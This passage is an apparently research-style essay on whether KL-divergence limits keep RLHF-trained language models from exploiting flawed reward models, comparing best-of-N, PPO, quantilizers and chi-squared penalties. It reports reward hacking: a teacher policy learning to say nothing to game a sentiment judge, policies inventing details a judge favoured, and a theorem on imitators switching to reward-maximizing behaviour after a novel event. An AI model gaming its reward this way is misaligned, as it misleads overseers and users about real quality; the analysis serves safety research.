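Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N with a judge trained on 500 artificial comparisons. At N = 16 and above, best-of-N did worse than a single random action from the same source. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of just 1.8 nats. A robot replans at every step, so its errors can build up in a way that errors in a single written answer cannot. Still, there is no reason to think that harm begins only at a large KL divergence.

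### How much KL a wrong answer needs

In most of these experiments the models wrote out their reasoning, so exact repeats should be rare and the conversions from N to nats should be about right. If the models had replied with a single letter, the figures would be much too high, because with four equally likely options the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats, even at N = 8192.

This also means that most of the 5 or 8 nats has little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gets a question right 17.3% of the time, and a new policy gets it right only 1.7% of the time, the two accuracies from BigBench-Hard. If right answers keep their old proportions among themselves, and wrong answers do too, the divergence is

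0.017 × log(0.017/0.173) + 0.983 × log(0.983/0.827) ≈ 0.13 nats

Improvements need just as little divergence. Raising accuracy from 20% to 47%, about the same relative gain as Mistral-7B's best result on MATH, takes 0.18 nats. The rest of best-of-N's divergence comes from how it chooses among right answers and among wrong ones, for example by favoring longer or tidier ones. A KL budget small enough to prevent the collapse would therefore also prevent most of the improvement.

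A large change in behaviour can also leave the measured true reward about the same. Wang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning against two judges of equal accuracy, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The policies ended up 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, far beyond what best-of-N could reach. True reward levelled off but hardly fell. The researchers then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist, and asked them ordinary factual questions.

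| Policy | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen judge | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama judge | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen judge | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama judge | 30% | 98% |

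Policies trained with the Qwen judge invented details almost every time. Those trained with the Llama judge mostly stopped inventing details, but they also stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up instead, which may or may not be an improvement depending on what the user needed.

Part of this was visible before any training, when the Qwen judge already scored invented details higher than an honest admission of uncertainty, by about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. The Llama judge gave no such bonus on the Qwen policy's answers.

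## Does the argument carry over from selection to reinforcement learning?

The argument partly carries over. A limit of six nats from the reference allows a trained model that behaves like best-of-1000. In practice, reinforcement learning raises the judge's score less per nat than selection does, so a trained model at six nats has probably gained less than best-of-1000 would. But policies trained under strict limits of 10 and 20 nats have exploited a crude judge, and much of today's training has looser limits or none.

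### Two readings of the same number

Hilton and Gao wrote in a 2022 post for OpenAI that best-of-N suits only a small amount of optimization compared with reinforcement learning. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-N needs about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence. They hoped that better reward models and training methods would eventually allow much larger divergences.

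The opposite reading is that a few nats must be enough for strong selection, since best-of-1000 costs only 5.9.

The two readings are factually compatible. Six nats is small compared with the divergence reinforcement learning can reach, but large compared with the divergence needed to find many of a judge's errors. The second comparison matters more for a KL limit set as a precaution, provided that a trained policy can do as much with six nats as selection can.

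Hilton and Gao gave a reason to doubt this, writing that "not all nats are equal". They found that best-of-N makes better use of its KL divergence than reinforcement learning does when the divergence is small, but needs far too much computation when it is large. One of their examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64, which has a divergence of 3.2 nats by the formula, did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest this was partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

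### Selection gets more out of each nat

Stiennon and colleagues listed the KL divergences of the summarization policies they trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column below shows the N at which best-of-N would have the same divergence, calculated from the formula.

| Policy trained with PPO | β | KL divergence (nats) | N with the same divergence |
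|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, first judge | 0.35 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.3 billion, third judge | 0.10 | 3.8 | 120 |
| 1.3 billion, third judge | 0.07 | 9.4 | 33,000 |
| 1.3 billion, third judge | 0.05 | 19.0 | 490 million |
| 1.3 billion, final judge | 0.05 | 18.0 | 180 million |
| 6.7 billion, final judge | 0.05 | 14.0 | 3.3 million |

The strictest best-of-N policy listed was best-of-512, at 5.2 nats. The two final reinforcement learning policies, at 14 and 18 nats, were about three times as far from their starting points, even though a summary had at most 48 tokens. If the same divergence implied the same selectivity for both methods, the 18-nat policy would have been as selective as picking the best of 180 million summaries.

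It almost certainly wasn't. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average score from the judge, people rated their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had larger KL divergences. Gao and colleagues later found the same inefficiency. The difference in sampling temperature makes the comparison inexact, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

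A policy can also diverge a lot and still write good summaries. People preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model roughly ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In a separate test with an earlier judge, Stiennon and colleagues optimized much further, to a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. As optimization increased, quality rose and then fell, and eventually the judge's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

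The mathematics explains why best-of-N does so well. Gui and colleagues worked out which policy has the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(c × rank) and rescales, with a larger c for a larger divergence. Its win rate and divergence are

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c × win rate − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats and a win rate of 66.7%. The best possible win rate at that divergence is 67.6%, and this gap is the largest for any N. Best-of-1000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats, and its win rate equals the best possible at that divergence to six decimal places. No training method could noticeably beat best-of-1000 on win rate at the same divergence, but a method could easily do worse.

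These figures assume that answers never repeat. Beirami and colleagues calculated the true divergences in two examples where answers can repeat, and found that best-of-N still came close to the best possible win rate. It also did better than rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one meets a fixed threshold.

Best-of-N can fall further short of optimal when the goal is a high average score instead of a high win rate. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, it stayed clearly below the best possible average for its divergence until N reached about 50. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* identifies the one case in which, assuming no ties, best-of-N is exactly optimal for the average score. The penalized policy multiplies probabilities by e^(score/β) and best-of-N multiplies them by N × rank^(N−1), so the two match when the score is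 a constant plus a multiple of log(rank). Such scores have a maximum, and most answers fall only a little short of it.

The same paper proves that the two policies also become alike for very long answers, if each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and the score is a sum over small pieces of the answer. But the proof is about the divergence per token, so the policies could still differ considerably over a whole answer.

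Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression for the most that any policy can gain in average score. For the policy that maximizes score minus β times the divergence,

gain in average score = β × [KL(new ‖ reference) + KL(reference ‖ new)]

In the Titanic example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.536 and 0.548 nats, which add up to the gain of 1.08, from 2.00 to 3.08. The researchers showed how to estimate this ceiling before any training, from ordinary answers and their scores. They tested best-of-N, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other) on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to the ceiling, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it at every divergence tested.

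In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) trained a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It achieved only about half of the gain that the ideal penalized policy would have achieved at the same divergence. They only studied divergences up to 0.10 nats. If a trained policy also achieved half the gain of best-of-1000 at 5.91 nats, it would raise a normally distributed score by 1.6 standard deviations, about as much as best-of-12, instead of 3.24.

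In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) also call best-of-N optimal, but in a different sense. With a well-chosen N, it achieves the highest win rate on the true reward that any method can reach with a limited number of samples and a judge that sometimes ranks pairs of answers wrongly. They stress that too large an N still leads to exploitation of the judge. Their result doesn't show how much improvement a nat of KL divergence allows.

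### Why inefficiency is a poor safeguard

The objection accurately describes current training. If a PPO policy is six nats from its reference, a developer shouldn't conclude that its answers are one-in-a-thousand by the judge's standards.

But a KL limit doesn't force a policy to use divergence inefficiently. The ideal policies in these proofs are the optima of penalized training, with either the score or the rank as the reward. PPO misses them because the algorithm is imperfect, so a better algorithm would bring trained models closer to the efficiency of best-of-N under the same KL limit.

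Gui and colleagues trained models to imitate best-of-N. They drew eight answers to each prompt and trained on both the best and the worst. Their model had a much higher win rate than models trained with other methods that changed answer length as little. Training on the best answers alone barely improved on the reference model. Such methods are useful to developers who want to avoid generating N answers to every prompt, but the trained model would copy the judge's errors as well as its good choices.

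Training can also amplify a rare flaw far more than best-of-N can at the same divergence. Best-of-1000 raises a one-in-a-million flaw to only one answer in a thousand. A trained policy that used the same 5.91 nats on that flaw alone could show it in about 48% of its answers. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but training also responds to their size, so an enormous score for the flaw would push the policy towards it.

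The flaw would first have to turn up during training. Each of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO runs produced a million summaries, so a flaw that rare might have turned up once or not at all. More common flaws would turn up many times.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of a trained policy under a fixed KL budget. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in conversations between a teacher and a student, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

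The reference policy was Mixtral playing the teacher. The researchers kept Mixtral's weights fixed and trained one added layer, which took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its next-token probabilities.

They had first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed β. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and with β high enough to prevent this, the policy learned nothing. They therefore gave the policy a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the added layer set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program blended the adjusted probabilities with Mixtral's original ones until the divergence was within that amount. After each token, the program subtracted the log of the chosen token's probability ratio from the budget.

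The budgets were 10 and 20 nats, which correspond to best-of-60,000 and best-of-1.3-billion over whole conversations. These limits are stricter than the ones developers normally use.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then typically said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies take up very few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all 10 nats moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

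Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines, so the policy could continue the pattern with almost no additional divergence.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first policy named.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
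|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is an imperfect judge too, but a reader of the transcripts could hardly miss the silence.

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and trained the policies further with the same total divergence budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The switch added to the divergence only once, and a longer conversation left the policy more time after it.

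Cohen and colleagues did three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable if the question is what a successful optimizer can do within 10 nats, but it means the results don't show how reliably training finds the exploit. Including the discarded run would probably have made the 10-nat policy look closer to Mixtral.

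The experiment counters the claim that reinforcement learning is too inefficient to do much harm with a small KL budget. PPO was inefficient here, but it still found an exploit that needed little divergence. However, the smaller budget was well above 5.9 nats and already gave a milder result than the larger one, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at six nats. The judge was also unusually easy to exploit. If the reward model had scored silence as a bad lesson, this strategy would not have worked, though others might have.

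### Why exploits can be cheap for an imitator

Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem that may explain why such exploits need so little divergence. In the theorem, an ideal imitator watches trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. It considers every computer program that could describe their behaviour, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Any program that describes the people well can be given an extra instruction to stop acting like them and start maximizing the reward when a certain event first happens. Until then, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can lower the altered program's weight relative to the original's. If the added instruction is Δ bits long, the altered program has at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight.

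When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 1/2^Δ. A policy can imitate people until the event, which adds no KL divergence, and then maximize the reward forever. Its total KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats, however long it continues. The people might never have behaved this way, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out.

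More data helps very little. The event has to be new, so the simplest event that qualifies becomes more complicated as the imitator sees more data. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with driverless cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no earlier car has met, despite enormous datasets.

Another, simpler problem with using an imitator as the reference is that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the imitator doesn't limit its divergence from the people being imitated. Suppose the people would never do a certain thing, but the imitator does it once in a million times. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never would.

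Always following a pattern that Mixtral produces once in 22,026 conversations requires a KL divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained policy in the experiment was further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

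The theorem isn't a prediction about budgets of six or 20 nats. The added instruction has to include a search for high-reward actions, and even 100 characters of ordinary program text take up 800 bits, which would allow a divergence of up to 555 nats. A more compact programming language would lower this figure, but the proof doesn't establish by how much. The theorem's more useful result is that the divergence needed to switch doesn't grow with how long the policy acts.

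Real language models are also much weaker predictors than the ideal imitator. The experiment supports the claim that switching to simple behaviour takes little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing strategies tend to be simple, since silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward.

Training for reasoning can produce a more ordinary kind of low-divergence exploit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a model that earns a reward when its final answer matches the majority of its own attempts, with a KL penalty on every token. Changing only the final answer can earn the same reward as changing the whole chain of reasoning, while adding to the penalty at a few tokens instead of many. If the reference gives a certain answer 10% of the time, always giving that answer adds only 2.3 nats of divergence. The argument is informal, but it fits the finding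 that training often changes a small share of tokens.

### How recent training uses the KL term

Most training from human feedback includes a KL penalty, but practitioners differ on whether to use one when a program can check the answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO and a KL penalty, while some researchers argued in 2025 that the penalty was too conservative for long chains of reasoning and should be dropped.

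Experiments on removing the KL penalty have had mixed results. In tests on models that handle images and text, *APO* (2025) found that reasoning improved faster at first without the penalty but later got worse, and the models scored lower on general benchmarks. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that removing the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept the penalty for tasks with checkable answers and left it out of the main runs on other tasks.

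A KL penalty doesn't always keep a policy near the original model, because the reference may be a later copy of the policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, but the reference there was a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a penalty towards a fixed reference eventually outweighed the reward and slowed learning, and therefore periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy of the policy. If a behaviour became ten times as common before each of three replacements, it would be 1000 times as common as in the original model, but the KL divergence from the newest reference would be zero just after the third replacement.

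The penalties can also be very small. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001. At that setting, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty on 1000 nats of divergence. This figure is rough because training code often rescales rewards, but nobody could rely on such a penalty to keep a policy within six nats.

They also tested whether a stronger penalty would help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on new problems peaked, then continued training from the peak model, using it as the reference. Without a penalty, accuracy fell. A penalty weight β of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a β of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. A program checked the answers, so a faulty learned reward model can't explain the fall. Instead, the model had learned patterns that earned rewards on its training problems but didn't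 carry over to others.

Huang, Wu and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence from the policy to the reference, which the penalty targets. The divergence from the reference to the policy fell much less, because the policy had stopped using many of the reference's ways of solving problems, and dropping them added little to the penalty.

You can't work out the total divergence from β alone, because it also depends on the size of the rewards, the algorithm and the length of training. In Stiennon and colleagues' table, lowering β from 0.07 to 0.05 with the same judge doubled the divergence from 9.4 to 19.0 nats. Training recipes are usually described by β, so it is hard to say how far most recent models have moved in total. The lowest divergence among Wang and colleagues' trained policies was 112 nats, and best-of-N would need about 10^49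 answers to each prompt to match it.

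## What does a KL limit still guarantee, and would another measure do better?

A KL limit restricts how common any behaviour can become, including behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. A limit of six nats is loose, because a behaviour found in one in a million of the reference policy's answers could appear in nearly half of the new policy's answers. Limits on the probability ratio or the chi-squared divergence restrict rare behaviours much more tightly. But they also restrict rare good answers, and developers would still have to test what the new policy does.

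### How common a behaviour can become

Take any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as inventing a source. Let p be its share of the reference policy's answers and q its share of the new policy's. If we record only whether each answer has the behaviour, the two policies become two coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. By the data processing inequality, throwing away the rest of the answer can't increase the KL divergence. Therefore

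q × log(q/p) + (1−q) × log((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(new ‖ reference)

A behaviour is certain when q = 1, which makes the left side log(1/p). A KL limit of 5.91 nats therefore allows any behaviour to become certain if the reference shows it in at least one answer in 368. A one-in-a-million behaviour can reach a probability of at most 48%, as mentioned earlier. A policy can reach exactly these maximums by raising the probability of every answer with the behaviour by one factor and lowering all the others by another, so KL divergence alone can't give a tighter bound.

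At the same divergence, best-of-1000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 0.1%, because it never multiplies a probability by more than 1,000. To guarantee that 0.1% limit with a KL budget, a developer would have to set the budget at 0.0059 nats, a thousandth of the 5.91 nats for best-of-1000. A 5.91-nat budget therefore limits rare behaviours much more loosely than best-of-1000 does.

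The bound also tightens very slowly as behaviours get rarer. A limit of 5.91 nats guarantees that a behaviour stays below 1% of answers only if the reference model produces it less than about once in 10^259 answers.

### The case for a KL limit

The guarantee is weak at six nats, but it holds for every judge, training method and behaviour, and nobody has to list the behaviours in advance. It is strong when the budget is small. By Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's share can change by more than √(KL/2), so a budget of 0.02 nats keeps every change within 10 percentage points.

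If the reference would never do something, a policy with a finite KL divergence from it will never do it either. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a limit on total variation distance. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let a policy do something in 1% of its answers that the reference would never do. They prove that a reward maximizer under such a limit makes an action more likely only if the action is optimal according to the judge, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If those optimal actions are the dangerous ones, all the probability the policy shifts goes to dangerous actions.

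Practical experience also supports a KL limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues associate smaller KL penalties with more exploitation of the judge. The RLHF Book notes that many other restraints have been introduced in papers and then dropped from the next model in the same line of research, while the KL term has stayed.

### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL limit protects true reward depends partly on how the judge's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as the true reward plus an error. The penalized policy weights each answer by e^(score/β), which equals e^(true reward/β) × e^(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor has no effect on how the true reward is distributed. Some of the policy's divergence then comes from favoring errors that happen to raise the score, but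 the rest still improves the true reward.

For example, suppose the true reward and the error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At 5.91 nats, the true reward rises by 2.43 standard deviations, compared with 3.44 for a perfect judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

Heavy-tailed errors are different. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous values are rare but not extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

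The trick is to very occasionally produce answers with very large errors. Suppose the share of reference answers with an error above t is 1/t³, and errors are unrelated to true reward. The three policies below make errors above t more common and otherwise behave like the reference.

| Error threshold t | Reference answers above t | New policy's answers above t | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average judge's score | Rise in average true reward |
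|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0 |

If the share of scores above t were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, raising the average score by 10 in this way would take about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Larger errors then raise the score without adding divergence, so training favors them even when quality falls. A judge with a maximum score would prevent this, but a maximum can cause other problems. For example, clipping a stock-trading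 agent's rewards would remove its incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, the researchers tested two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

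Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. They found no sign of heavy tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

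This is reassuring about one danger, but thin tails aren't enough unless the judge's errors are also independent of true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that real judges' errors are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, true reward follows a bell curve, and the judge makes errors only on answers whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are thin-tailed and average zero. But a very high score is much more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a large error than from an excellent answer, so under very strict selection nearly all the winners are ordinary.

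Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. They conclude that KL penalties can't be the whole reason training from human feedback has worked so far.

### Setting the budget from the data

If a KL limit is to protect true reward, its size should depend on how much the judge has learned. Aouad and colleagues derive such a relationship from a simplified model, in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K can gain at most

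σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The K part is the ceiling for normal scores mentioned earlier. The other part comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise the ceiling. The researchers therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). They also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve gains of the same order as the ceiling, even with noisy labels.

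To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The training sets had 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always 300 per prompt. For each judge, they ran best-of-N with N up to 8192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

These peaks grew roughly with √(log M). That curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels matched the gold model's preferences, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had reversed a third of them. Curves that grew with M or √M fitted much worse, but one that grew with log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence for logarithmic growth than for the exact square root. Replacing best-of-N with an approximation of the ideal penalized policy gave similar results.

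The law alone can't determine a budget because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. For example, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Adjusting a budget this way seems better than copying 8 nats from another project.

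However, the fits describe how high the peaks were, not the KL divergence at which they occurred. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human labels or trained policies. The formula also limits how much a policy can gain but not how much harm it can do.

### Capping the probability ratio

Best-of-1000 is safer than its KL divergence implies because it limits how much more likely any answer can become. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor that is built around such a cap. Her "quantilizer" applies the strict cut described earlier to a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average of any hidden harm by at most 100.

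The cap matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one reference answer in a million causes $1 million in damage, an average of $1 per answer. A cap of 1000 keeps the average below $1000, while a KL budget of 5.91 nats would allow it to reach about $478,000.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization if actions can be much worse than the judge's score suggests but not much better. The second condition matters because the reference's hidden benefits could balance its hidden harms. The reference would then look harmless on average, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the reference has any guarantee.

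Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed reward. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the flaw in all three tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

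The main drawback of a cap is that it limits improvement as well as damage. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 1000 keeps the success rate at 0.1% or less. Loosening the cap allows more improvement but also weakens the safety guarantee, as the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out.

Caps also multiply over repeated choices. Ten consecutive messages, each chosen by best-of-1000, could make a particular conversation up to 10^30 times as likely. For a trained policy, the cap is also hard to check. A developer can estimate the average log ratio from a sample of answers, but the largest ratio may belong to an answer that isn't in the sample.

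### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared limit lies between a KL budget and a ratio cap, because squaring the probability ratios makes one enormous ratio count for much more than it does in KL divergence. For a behaviour with share p before and q after, the equivalent of the KL bound is

(q−p)² / (p × (1−p)) ≤ chi-squared divergence

The table gives the largest share of the new policy's answers that could show a behaviour under each of the three limits. Each limit is set at its value for best-of-1000.

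| Share of the reference's answers | KL limit of 5.91 nats | Chi-squared limit of 499 | Ratio cap of 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 71% | 22% | 10% |
| one in a million | 48% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| one in a billion | 32% | 0.07% | 0.0001% |

None of the limits does much to control a flaw found in 1% of answers. For very rare behaviours, the other two limits are far stricter than the KL limit. They would also rule out all three policies in the heavy-tailed example, because those policies make rare answers at least 100,000 times as likely.

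*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed chi-squared penalties for training directly on preference data. Under such a penalty, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, and is zero below a cut-off. In the Titanic example, when each penalty is tuned to give an average proxy reward of 3.00, the wrong answer appears 30% of the time with the chi-squared penalty and 39% of the time with the KL penalty. The average true reward is 1.80 with chi-squared and 1.43 with KL.

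The chi-squared divergence also limits how misleading the judge's score can be. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain differs from the gain in the judge's score by at most

standard deviation of the judge's errors × √(chi-squared divergence)

The errors are measured on the reference model's own answers. If scores follow a bell curve, this bound guarantees a real gain from best-of-8 as long as the standard deviation of the errors is less than about 79% of that of the scores. For best-of-1000, the limit falls to about 15%. When a developer knows only how much the errors vary, a suitably tuned chi-squared rule gives the best possible worst-case result.

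Chi-squared selection can be too cautious. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compared selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks, with N up to 1024. Chi-squared selection avoided the late fall in true reward but stopped improving early, even when the judge was good enough to justify stronger selection.

Their own method looks at how the judge's scores are spread near the top for each prompt, then chooses a rule between the exponential and the straight line. It reached higher true rewards than chi-squared selection without the late fall. The spread differed widely among 500 prompts, which suggests that no fixed rule suits them all. (They call a distribution heavy-tailed when many scores crowd near a fixed maximum, so their results don't contradict the tests of Pythia and Starling.)

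In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, chi-squared and exponential weights gave similar true rewards at the same KL divergence. The chi-squared rule helped mainly because it stayed closer to the reference, so a smaller KL budget might have given much of the same benefit in these experiments.

### A safer reference

All these limits restrict distance from the reference, so they are only as trustworthy as the reference. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. It takes several plausible models of how trusted people behave and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

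If an accurate model of the people is among those considered, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the people. The budget would completely rule out any behaviour the people would never show. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and it might often stop to ask for help.

### Testing the new policy directly

Direct tests can distinguish good changes from bad ones, which no measure of distance can do. They are also easier after optimization than before, because if training raised a flaw's frequency from one in a million to 48%, ten answers would almost certainly include it. Flaws that stay rare take many more answers to rule out. A tester needs about 3000 answers without the flaw to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in a thousand, and has to be able to recognize it.

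Bakshi and Bose tested the judge on the options it would have to choose between. In one setting, their judge agreed with 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true quality of the planner's own proposals. They therefore ranked 100 pairs of those proposals by true reward, checked how many pairs the judge ordered correctly, and used the result to decide how hard to search. If the judge did no better than chance, the planner didn't search.

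With this check, the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs, compared with 11 of 20 under hard search with a judge trained on 500 artificial comparisons. On a task where searching helped, however, the check made the planner too cautious, which reduced the gain.

In most of these tests, the rankings came from the simulator's true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have. When one of the researchers ranked the pairs instead, and the judge had learned from the same person's labels, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10, though it barely searched. Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for this restored the first person's result to 10 out of 10. But a test can't reveal a mistake that the tester and the judge share, so a policy should be checked by someone other than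 the person whose preferences trained its judge.
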